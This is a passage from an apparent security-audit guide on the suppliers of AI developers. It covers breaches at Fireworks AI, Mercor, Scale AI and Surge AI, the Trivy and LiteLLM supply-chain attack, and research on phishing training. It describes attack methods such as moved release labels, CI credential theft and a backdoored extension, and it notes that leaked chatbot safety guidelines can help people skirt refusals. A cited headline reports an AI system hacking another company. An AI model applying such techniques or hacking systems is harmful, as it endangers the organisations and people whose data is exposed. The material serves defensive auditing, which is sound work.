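| October 6 | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and starts containment |
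| October 7 | An intruder uses stolen credentials to read Uber's data |
| October 9 | Fireworks notifies Uber, which cuts the connection |
| October 24 | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
| October 29 | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered add-on for about 11 hours |
| November 2 | Fireworks notifies Notion |

In the first intrusion, someone used a Fireworks employee's credentials to read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, where they had stored keys. Fireworks blames a criminal group that resells access to AI models at the victims' expense. It has not said how the group got the employee's credentials. In the second intrusion, the attacker got tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Uber's dates match those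 of the first intrusion. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

**Uber** had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks' work. It held images of drivers' licenses and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth. At least 16,236 drivers were affected, according to state filings cited in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The stolen credentials did not give access to Uber's other systems, its cloud security team oversaw the storage area, and alerts were on. But Uber's lawyer wrote to Iowa's attorney general that the alerts did not go off "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials" and data flows that the compromise at Fireworks had made possible. The theft apparently looked too much like Fireworks' ordinary work to trigger them.

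The alarm test would have been the best chance to find this weakness. An examiner with Fireworks' real credentials could have copied a batch of dummy licenses and seen that nobody reacted. A network limit might have helped less, because the filing suggests the intruder's traffic may have come through Fireworks' own systems. Uber could also have kept less in the storage area. If Fireworks' job was to extract the text, which the stolen data suggests but Uber hasn't confirmed, Uber could have deleted each image soon afterwards.

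The intruder read Uber's data a day after Fireworks found the misuse, and Uber learned of it two days after that. A warning on October 6 might have let Uber cut the connection in time. An auditor can test for this delay by asking the supplier to name, within an hour, every customer whose data a given employee's account can reach. The developer can also rehearse disconnecting the supplier, because a security team that has never done it may hesitate for fear of breaking a product.

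Cursor had limited the lost key to read-only access, so a thief could copy the session records Cursor shared with Fireworks but not alter them. Fewer than 0.05 percent of users had records there, and the working credentials in them belonged to fewer than 0.01 percent of customers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Those credentials were still enough to open Cursor's support tools and other internal services. Because most of the records were from 2025, some of the credentials had probably been valid for nine months or more, and a 90-day expiry might have disabled them by October.

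Cursor's monitoring detected unusual activity, and the company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. By then the attackers had another credential, which let them publish add-ons to Cursor's marketplace. They used it to offer a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which tried to give them lasting access to each developer's computer. At most 5,000 users received it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that Phorion, a Mac security firm, found the tampered copy, and places it on Open VSX, a public marketplace. But Cursor says that only its own stored copy of the marketplace was affected.

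After a key leaks, a customer has to trace the access paths from it, as when ranking suppliers. Network Security Magazine reports that Cursor detected the last malicious activity on November 1, three days after the tampered extension appeared.

**Notion** used Fireworks to sort its users' AI chats by topic, so that companies could see how their staff used the assistant. The intruder took transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts did not identify the writer, but some users had typed passwords or keys into their chats. Notion says that Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data, but did not explain in its notice why the transcripts were stored, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). An examiner could have tested that promise by sending a dummy chat containing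 a unique phrase, waiting a week, and watching Fireworks' staff search for it. The search would have to include development machines, since the second intruder got into those.

On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that the intruder had reached a small dataset, which at first looked like artificial test data. Notion still disconnected Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. Fireworks warned on November 6 that real customer data might be involved and confirmed it on November 8. On November 11, Notion revoked the keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages. It could not revoke keys to other companies' services, so users had to replace those themselves. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* points out that deleting a record that contains a key does not disable the key.

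Before the breach, Fireworks AI stated in its documentation that it followed least privilege in all its environments, meaning that each account had only the access its task needed. It also described real-time monitoring for unusual activity. The monitoring claim holds up fairly well, as Fireworks reported finding the first misuse itself and detecting the second intrusion on the day it happened. The least-privilege claim looks weaker. Fireworks' repairs included removing unnecessary elevated privileges and making it harder to create unauthorized credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. So some accounts had more access than they needed, a problem that comparing permissions with tasks is designed to find. It isn't known whether the intruder used any of those extra privileges.

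Uber did not name Fireworks in its notices to drivers. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* reported that TechCrunch identified the company and Uber then confirmed it. None of the three customers seems to have said whether it had audited Fireworks before October. Uber and Cursor could have run the most useful tests without Fireworks' permission, because the storage, keys and alerts were theirs.

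## Checking contractors' screening, training and handling of documents

A contractor whose account has exactly the right permissions can still leak what it lets them read. A grader who can open one guide can photograph it, describe it to a friend or paste it into a chatbot, and an access review won't show any of this. In one version of the Mythos case, a contractor misused a legitimate account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated spying through people, and weaknesses in how a company manages its own staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states.

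Reviewers therefore also check how the supplier chooses, trains and supervises its workers. The table pairs the paperwork that suppliers usually offer with a test of behavior.

| Subject | Record that proves little | Test of behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and background | A "clear" result from a screening company | Video-call ten workers without notice and compare each face with the identity document on file |
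| Confidentiality | A signed agreement | Search forums, résumés and portfolio sites for the project's code name |
| Training | A completion certificate | Send a simulated phishing message and time the first report of it |
| Supervision | An organization chart | Pick one worker's submissions from last week and ask who looked at them |
| Personal devices | A policy that bans downloads | Try to download, print and copy a guide on an ordinary home laptop |
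| End of work | A signed exit checklist | Pick five people who finished last month and check whether their logins, chat groups and document links still work |

An examiner can also test a confidentiality agreement by asking several graders what they may tell a friend about the project. If half of them think they may name the customer, they probably signed the agreement without reading it.

Most data workers use their own computers. A supplier can send them laptops it controls or have them work through a remote desktop that blocks copying. Workers can still photograph the screen with a phone, but photographing a 200-page guide takes much longer than downloading it.

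### Levels of screening

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to the most sensitive models and to critical security systems. Everyone fills in a detailed background disclosure modeled on SF-86, the form that the US government uses for security clearances. Higher levels add further checks and obligations:

| Level | What the level adds |
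|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Baseline checks, a standard confidentiality agreement, and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel, and a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Special rules for people who look after model weights, and restrictions after they leave |

The draft calls for new screening every 18 months at level 1, the lowest, and every 13 months at level 5, the highest. If someone runs into debt or comes under pressure from a foreign government at a random moment, the next screening is on average nine months away at level 1 and six and a half at level 5. The difference is small, so the draft also relies on monitoring between screenings and on a new screening when monitoring raises a concern. According to the draft, private companies can learn only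 a limited amount about a person, and adequate vetting against the strongest states may require a government's help.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels for protecting algorithmic insights. Level 2 introduces staff training and formal offboarding, a set procedure for ending a person's access. Level 3 adds spot checks and a program to detect insiders who steal. Levels 4 and 5 require measures such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that most companies can reach level 2 quickly, and they let each company choose its own target.

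### Applying the levels to short-term workers

Both schemes suit permanent staff better than data workers. A data vendor with 3,000 people at work at any time, who stay for three months on average, would take on 12,000 people a year. If a full background check takes ten hours, the vendor would need 120,000 hours of checking a year, or nearly 70 full-time investigators. Almost nobody would stay long enough for a second screening. The vendor would also be storing 12,000 new disclosure forms a year, and hackers stole forms like these from the US Office of Personnel Management.

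Some of the other obligations would be hard to enforce. Many graders work for several vendors at once, so a limit on second jobs would exclude a large part of the workforce. A vendor can more realistically ask graders to declare their other projects, and avoid giving the same grader similar work for two rival developers.

Insider-threat programs also have difficulty with remote contractors. According to NIST guidance reprinted in the SL5 draft, workplace conflict and growing resentment often precede insider crimes. A manager may notice these signs in someone they see every day, but nobody is likely to notice them in a remote grader who communicates with the vendor through a task queue.

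The levels become practical if the vendor applies them according to what each person can access. At the labeling firm in the earlier example, only the eight project managers need every grading guide. Checking each manager for ten hours takes 80 hours, compared with 1,040 for everyone on the project. The graders would get an identity check and a short agreement, and each would see only one guide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of division compartmentalization and treat it as the central principle of protecting insights. I think it also protects more than vetting does where the workforce changes every few months, because it limits the loss from people whom no background check would have flagged.

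Offboarding has to be faster for short-term workers. At the 3,000-person vendor, about 33 people leave every day. If closing their access takes a week, roughly 230 people at any moment can open material they no longer need. If it takes a day, about 33 can. But many contractors never formally leave. Their project ends, they wait for another, and nobody records a last day. If access expires with the project unless a manager renews it, closing it doesn't depend on someone recording that date. An examiner can test this by choosing a finished project and checking who can still open its files.

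### Workers under false identities

A background check usually examines a name, which may not belong to the person doing the work. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, reported that it had hired a remote software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. The new employee was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. The check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record.

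KnowBe4's security team found the problem when the laptop it had sent out began loading malicious software. The company said it lost no data. It has since sent laptops for new employees to a pickup point, where the employees have to show photo identification.

Checking where a worker connects from can fail to detect someone working abroad, because an accomplice can keep the worker's laptop in the United States while the worker controls it remotely. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting such laptops. According to the Justice Department, her scheme placed workers at more than 300 companies.

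At data vendors, the person doing the work may also lack the claimed expertise. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by Inc., about a program in which Scale AI, a large data vendor, was supposed to supply experts to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning, and some of them still got paid. The documents concern quality and don't show that anyone used a false name, but a vendor that pays supposed experts for gibberish is not checking closely who they are. Workers who had a chatbot write their answers may also have pasted the project's material into another company's system.

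An examiner can look for false identities in records the vendor already keeps. Signs include several workers being paid into one bank account or logging in from one home, and work being submitted around the clock. These can have innocent explanations, such as a couple who both grade answers, so the next step is a video call. The caller should check the person's face and ask about their recent work, since somebody who rents out an account can still appear on camera.

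### Does security training work?

A supplier can easily produce training records, and a customer may take them as evidence that staff will recognize a fraudulent message. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether training helps staff do so, from a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organization.

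The trial ran for eight months in 2023 and covered 19,789 employees, whom the organization randomly divided into five groups. Everyone received one simulated phishing message a month, from a set of ten. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The pages gave either general advice or advice about that message, as either plain text or a series of questions. Anyone who clicked in the fifth group, the control, saw an ordinary error page.

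On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 percent). The effect is probably real, but the content of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31 percent for one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

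More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24 percent of visits. Those who had finished an interactive question-and-answer page had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who had received one without finishing it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who finished a plain-text page did no better than those who didn't. But the interactive pages take more effort and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been unusually careful.

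Every employee also had to take a yearly security course. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. The trial can't show how untrained employees would have behaved, but it gives an auditor little reason to give much weight to a recent certificate.

Proofpoint, which supplied the platform for the training pages, said the results were predictable from research on learning. Because the company sells such training, that reaction is more useful than the advice it went on to offer about improving it.

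Other trials have also found little benefit from training. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, which followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again, so the reminder may have been what helped. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training on 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and found no significant effect on how often they clicked or reported messages. A review of 69 studies by researchers at Leiden University, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but barely changes behavior. A high quiz score is therefore not much better evidence of safe behavior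 than a training certificate.

### Two later studies

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favorable recent result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies, all owned by one European group, through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated message had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

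The researchers argue that compulsory training may work where optional training fails. This is plausible, since the San Diego employees could close the training page. But the yearly course in San Diego was compulsory, and how recently employees had taken it made no clear difference. The European study also had no untrained group. It compared later months with January, before the training began. The messages ranged from one that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36 percent of recipients, so a change in the mix of messages could by itself produce a large rise or fall in the share of employees fooled. The researchers also found that awareness fluctuated as employees joined and left, which would be a much bigger problem at a data vendor.

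*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined why the same people keep clicking on simulated phishing emails, using logs from 17 campaigns that an American university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. People who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. The researchers estimated that the click itself, together with the training page that followed, raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

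Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, and the logs can't fully separate the effects of the two, so this is not evidence that training pages in general do harm. The page's design did seem to matter. The tendency to click again largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that asked people to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. The university did not assign the pages at random, so these are ideas for a trial more than settled findings. The finding about lasting differences is more useful for now, since a supplier can give people who click repeatedly a physical security key or narrower access without waiting for training to work.

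### Running a phishing test at a supplier

Suppose an examiner sends a simulated phishing message to the labeling firm's 104 workers. If 10 percent click, as in a typical month in San Diego, about ten people will. An improvement of 1.7 points would reduce that to about nine, but a thief may need only one. Even if a message fools just 1.8 percent of people, there is about an 85 percent chance that at least one of the 104 will click. The examiner should therefore assume that somebody will click and check what happens next, for example whether a second login step stops the intruder.

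Timing the first report is also useful. In 36 to 55 percent of the campaigns in Rozema and Davis's study, someone reported the message before anyone clicked. A fast report helps only if somebody acts on it, so the examiner should also record how long the supplier takes to block the link and warn everyone else. Many data workers use personal email accounts, where the supplier can't delete a message that has already arrived.

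When a supplier presents a falling click rate as proof that its program works, the examiner should ask to see the test messages, because the rate depends on how hard they are to recognize as phishing. Rozema and Davis rated their messages with the NIST Phish Scale, a standard measure of this difficulty, and click rates rose from 7 percent for easy messages to 15 percent for hard ones. A supplier could halve its rate by switching from hard messages to easy ones. A small firm also can't measure an effect the size of the one in the San Diego study, since it would have to send a single message to about 6,000 trained and 6,000 untrained people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

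UC San Diego Health told its employees that their results would not affect their jobs. Data workers need the same promise even more, because a vendor can stop sending them work without explanation, and people who expect to lose their income over a click have a good reason not to report it.

### Documents open to anyone with the link

Attackers do not need to fool a worker if the documents are already public. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale AI said it was investigating, and it turned off public sharing from the systems it manages.

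Surge AI, a competitor, had similar problems a month later. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), a story from Inc., reported that the company had left a large set of safety guidelines for contract workers in a public Google Doc. The guidelines covered subjects such as medical advice, violence and hate speech. In one example quoted by Futurism, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building but may describe in general terms how people avoid security. Such a document could help someone word a request to stay just inside the rules. Surge AI told Inc. that the document was several years old and only for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, a year before the story.

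Business Insider then found a Surge AI spreadsheet of websites for workers who were helping to train Anthropic's Claude (Price, 2025, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*). It listed more than 120 sites that workers could use, including Harvard University and Bloomberg, and others they were to avoid, including The New York Times and Reddit. Several of the permitted organizations said they had no agreement with Anthropic for such use, so the leak caused legal and public-relations trouble even though the list had little technical value. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder, and Surge AI quickly took it offline after Business Insider pointed it out.

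Journalists found all three exposures, though an ordinary audit could have found them first. A developer that read the June story about Scale AI could have asked its other data vendors that week to search for public files.

Anthropic's response shows where such a search has to look. A spokesperson said the vendor had made the document "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known it existed, as quoted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. A developer that keeps a perfect list of the documents it has sent out will still miss those that a supplier writes about the developer's project. The examiner therefore has to search the supplier's storage:

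1. An administrator at the supplier exports a list of every file that people outside the company can open, while the examiner watches.
2. The examiner opens a sample of the links in a browser that isn't logged in to anything, and notes which files a stranger could edit as well as read.
3. The examiner searches the public web and workers' forums for the project's code name and for links to its documents.
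4. The supplier closes the open files, and the examiner tries the same links again.

The first step misses copies in workers' personal accounts, which the supplier's administrator can't see. The third step sometimes finds these copies, and canary copies can help identify who leaked a document.

Open links also undo other controls. Even if the labeling firm limited each grader to one guide, a single public link to the folder would let anyone who has it open all of them. Closing a former worker's account doesn't end their access if they saved the link. Since visitors don't have to log in, the supplier usually can't tell afterwards who read the file.

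Vendors probably use open links because adding thousands of contractors to a document one by one is slow. A ban on public sharing may lead project managers to email guides as attachments, which are harder to take back. It is better to share each guide with a group whose membership is updated automatically from the project's staff list. The auditor can test this by having the vendor remove a dummy worker from the list and then trying to open the guide with that worker's account.

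## Tracing the software and sub-suppliers behind a supplier

A supplier whose accounts, staff and documents are in good order can still lose a developer's material through software that somebody else wrote. The Mercor breach of March 2026 began three steps away from the AI developers that bought data from Mercor. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free library for sending requests to AI models, and LiteLLM's team used Trivy, a free scanner for security flaws in software. Attackers tampered with Trivy, used what they stole through it to tamper with LiteLLM, and used what they stole through LiteLLM to get into Mercor. The developers had a contract only with Mercor, and some of their security staff may never have heard of Trivy or LiteLLM.

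### The scanner

Trivy is a free scanner owned by Aqua Security, which sells security products. Many software teams run it automatically whenever they change their code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used a faulty setting in Trivy's automation to steal a powerful access token in late February. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some, so the attackers could still get in.

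On March 19 the attackers published a Trivy release that stole credentials from the machines that ran it. They also changed versions that people were already using. Software teams usually refer to a version by a label, and whoever controls the project can move that label to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automation, so even a team that had picked an old version years earlier and never updated it got the malicious code. The real scan still ran afterwards and gave normal results.

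Trivy's team contained the attack in about three hours and published safe versions and guidance the next day. On March 22 the attackers got back in and published two more malicious copies. Aqua has found no sign that its commercial products were affected. Those products run on separate systems, and their copy of Trivy lags behind the free version and has to pass a security review before it is used.

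Aqua wrote this account of its own failure, though with help from Sygnia, an outside investigation firm. Robert points out in *Trivy Act IV Aqua Security response* that useful detail arrived only 13 days after the attack. LiteLLM was compromised on the fifth day, so teams that used Trivy had to act on the short early warnings.

### The library

The LiteLLM team believes that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a routine scan and read the credentials used to publish LiteLLM. The team blames running every step of its automated build process in one shared environment, using long-lived publishing credentials, and not fixing which version of Trivy the scan used.

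At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages, and they uploaded a second one soon afterwards. They skipped LiteLLM's normal release process. The malicious code was not in the source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed that source before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

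PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, or roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, so the number of infected machines was probably much smaller.

No audit found the tampering. The malware had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and engineers noticed the crashes. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that the theft could have continued unseen if the malware had been better written. This is plausible, given how normal the tampered Trivy scans looked. FutureSearch, an outside company, was the first to report the malicious release to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

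Estimates of the damage vary. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) reports that analysts at two security firms counted credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. Australian police estimate that the attackers' whole campaign, which included many other projects, hit more than 1,000 organizations and stole over 500,000 credentials. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that in August the police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group blamed for the attacks.

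### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor confirmed on March 31 that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. By then the extortion group Lapsus$ had said it had Mercor's data. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, but Nolan found it unclear how the group got the data. Lapsus$ published samples that seemed to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Such samples suggest that someone got in, but they don't show how much the intruders took.

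On June 25, Mercor (2026) published the results of its investigation and began notifying the people affected. The table compares Mercor's statements with claims by Lapsus$ and by people suing the company.

| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What Lapsus$ or the lawsuits claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | An intruder downloaded data (no figure given) | About four terabytes |
| Workers' records | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million people | 211 gigabytes, including Social Security numbers, with more than 40,000 people affected |
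| Interview videos and identity documents | Nothing specific | About three terabytes |
| Source code and internal systems | Nothing specific | 939 gigabytes |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Slack messages, tickets and details of customers' projects |

The two columns conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people would be 0.8 percent of five million, which a company could fairly call a very limited subset. The lawsuits are not independent evidence for the three sizes, which add up to about four terabytes. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, says the firm's complaint took the sizes from public reporting. The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found a loss of about four terabytes, but Mercor's June statement gives no amount. The claims also grew. Lapsus$ was earlier claiming hundreds of gigabytes, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms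 security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers filed in Massachusetts, states that the intruder had access to some systems between March 24 and March 30. Mercor's public statement omits these dates. The letter describes the detection as quick, but warnings about LiteLLM were public on March 24, so anyone who read them that day and replaced every exposed credential could have shut the intruder out almost a week earlier. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy.

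### What the AI developers did

The developers were mainly worried about their training methods, and The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have exposed several companies' methods. Halborn, a security company, states as fact in a blog post that the attacker took records of how OpenAI chooses training data, how Meta builds its reinforcement learning and how Anthropic labels outputs for safety. Halborn names no source, and no developer seems to have confirmed the claim. So far, only the group that guessed the address of Claude Mythos Preview is reported to have used such material.

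Mercor says the effect on customers was limited because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. It gave each customer separate findings and has not published them, so outsiders can't check this.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether its proprietary training data had leaked. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic made no public comment at the time. In June, Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. But teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship after a security review, so both statements can be true only if Mercor was not counting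 Meta.

Pausing work with a supplier protects only the material that the developer hasn't sent yet. The developer also has to ask the supplier to delete the guides it already holds, and check that it has done so.

Workers began suing Mercor on April 1, and by April 23 it faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). According to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, the first suit alleges that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data, limit who could see it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. Mercor calls the claims in the lawsuits speculative. An auditor could have checked all four points before the breach, but none of Mercor's customers seems to have said whether anyone did. Mercor's list of improvements includes regular replacement of all credentials,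 round-the-clock monitoring and an audit of all its outside software. Mercor doesn't say which of these it was already doing to some extent.

### Reviewing the chain

An examiner can trace a supplier's software and sub-suppliers in four steps. For each step, the table gives the likely effect on the Mercor chain if LiteLLM or Mercor had already been doing what the step checks for.

| Step | If LiteLLM had done it | If Mercor had done it |
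|---|---|---|
| Keep a full list of components and build tools | Limited the damage, and perhaps stopped the chain | Limited the damage |
| Fix versions and review updates | Stopped the chain | Stopped the chain |
| Keep credentials away from tools that don't need them | Stopped the chain | Limited the damage |
| Review sub-suppliers | Revealed the risk in Trivy | Revealed the risk in LiteLLM |

The examiner can ask the supplier for a list of its software's components, known as a software bill of materials. It should give the name and exact version of every outside package, including packages that other packages bring with them. LiteLLM warned that some people had installed the malicious version without choosing to, because an AI tool they used depended on it. The examiner can test the list by picking one running server and comparing the list with what is installed there. If the list has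 412 packages and the server has 431, the supplier needs to explain the other 19.

A list of what a product contains will usually leave out the tools used to build it, so the examiner should ask for those separately. A list of build tools would have been most useful to LiteLLM. Trivy's team published its warning on March 20, four days before the malicious LiteLLM release. If LiteLLM had looked up where it used Trivy and replaced every credential Trivy could reach, the stolen credentials might have been useless by March 24. For Mercor, the list would only have sped up the search for infected machines. An examiner can test this kind of search by naming a package and a date, then timing how long the supplier takes to find every machine that installed the package that day.

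The supplier also has to check its list against both official vulnerability databases and developers' public discussions, because the databases are updated too slowly to catch attacks that last 40 minutes. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub and studied 753 of them closely. They traced many of the problems to complex dependencies. They also note that a flaw can take up to 392 days to appear in official databases, while developers often discuss it in public much sooner. For example, users raised the alarm on GitHub when attackers hid cryptocurrency-mining software in the AI package Ultralytics.

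Long lists also produce many alerts about known flaws that don't affect the program. *SCARVA* (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify these irrelevant alerts. A single agent was unreliable and tended to answer "not affected", the more dangerous mistake. Adding a panel of judging agents raised the balanced accuracy of one model, Qwen 3.8, from 0.667 to 0.819, where guessing would score 0.5. The agents also leave a record of their reasoning that a person can check. This could save an examiner time on known flaws, but it wouldn't detect a release that had only just become malicious.

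**Auditors should check that versions are fixed and that someone reviews updates.** If versions are fixed, a program keeps installing the same releases until somebody decides to change them. The malicious LiteLLM versions first appeared on March 24 and were available only briefly, so at least one of Mercor's machines must have installed a release on the day it came out. A fixed version would have prevented that. LiteLLM's ready-made server package used fixed versions, and customers who ran it were unharmed.

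Fixing Trivy's version by its label would not have been enough, because the attackers moved the labels to tampered code. A supplier can instead fix a version by its hash, a string computed from the code that changes whenever the code does. Aqua now calls this the only reliable protection and warns that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the tampered versions. The examiner can check whether the supplier's build files use hashes or labels.

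Fixed versions eventually become outdated, so a supplier also needs a rule for accepting new ones. The simplest rule is to wait before installing a new release. LiteLLM has decided to add a waiting period, and GitHub and other platforms have introduced short delays before new releases install automatically, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026). A one-day wait would have avoided both the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked after 40 minutes, and the malicious Trivy release of March 19, which was available for a little over three hours.

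Waiting has some weaknesses:

- It works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and in LiteLLM's case that took a bug in the malware.
- It delays urgent repairs along with everything else, so the supplier needs a way to approve those early.
- It can fail if it relies on a version's recorded date. The attackers copied the original dates onto the tampered Trivy code, some of them from 2021.

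For the few packages that matter most, a supplier can compare the download with the project's public source code. After the attack, LiteLLM did this for its earlier releases to show they were clean. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious versions, because the public code didn't contain the malware.

**The examiner checks which build tools can read credentials.** A scanner needs to read code but doesn't need to publish releases. The examiner lists every tool in the supplier's build process, the credentials each tool can read and the ones it needs, and asks the supplier to remove access to the others. To test the change, the supplier replaces the scanner with a harmless step that prints the names of all the credentials it can read. At LiteLLM before March 24, that list would have included the credentials for publishing to PyPI.

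LiteLLM has since begun to separate its tests, security scans and publishing, and to replace its long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. It also signs its ready-made server packages, so users can check that they came from the team. A signature helps against a thief who has the upload credentials only if the signing key is kept elsewhere. In LiteLLM's old setup, a key kept with the other credentials would have been stolen too. Although these repairs closed one route into LiteLLM, attackers found another in October.

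Limiting credentials would also have helped Mercor, since the malware could take only what it found on the machines where it ran. The thieves would have gained very little from a test machine whose only key was to dummy data.

The supplier should also show that it can replace credentials completely. Trivy's team replaced most of its credentials on March 1, but the ones it missed led to the later attacks. Nearly five months after the LiteLLM attack, the researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by 24 Канал, said some of the stolen keys still worked, even though the affected organizations had said they had replaced them. After an incident, an examiner can ask for the full list of credentials and have the supplier check that each old one no longer works.

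The examiner should list every sub-supplier that stores the developer's material, including the supplier's chat and file-sharing services. The examiner then picks two or three and asks the supplier who approved them, what that person looked at and what the supplier did about any problems. An answer consisting only of certificates, like the two LiteLLM advertised, isn't worth much.

Maintainers of free software projects have no obligation to answer a supplier's questions, but a reviewer can learn a good deal without asking them. Many projects publish their build instructions, which can show whether the build uses fixed versions of its tools. The reviewer can also see how quickly the maintainers respond to security reports. If the findings are poor, the supplier can keep its own checked copy of the package, run it on a machine with few credentials, or stop using it.

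No one can review every link. If a supplier uses 400 packages and the project behind each one uses 20 build tools, there are 8,000 uses of a tool to check, even if many involve the same few tools. The examiner should start with packages that run on machines holding the developer's material or the keys to it. LiteLLM would have been among the first to check, because a program that connects to many AI services usually has a key for each of them. Trivy would have been easy to overlook, because people seldom think of security scanners as a risk.

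### When rivals share a supplier

After one breach at Mercor, several competing developers tried to find out what they had lost. A single faulty setup at the testing firm Irregular affected both Meta and Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company*.

Using more suppliers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a developer has 12 grading guides and each data vendor has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a year.

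| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach | Guides exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor has all 12 guides | 2% | 12 |
| Four vendors have 3 guides each | 7.8% | 3 |
| Four vendors have all 12 guides | 7.8% | 12 |

The first two arrangements lose the same number of guides on average. The second suits material that is valuable only as a whole, such as a large dataset. It is worse for a training method that appears in every guide, because a thief needs only one. The third is the worst for any material, and a developer can easily end up with it by sending the same folder to each new vendor. It also leaves the developer with four vendors to audit instead of one.

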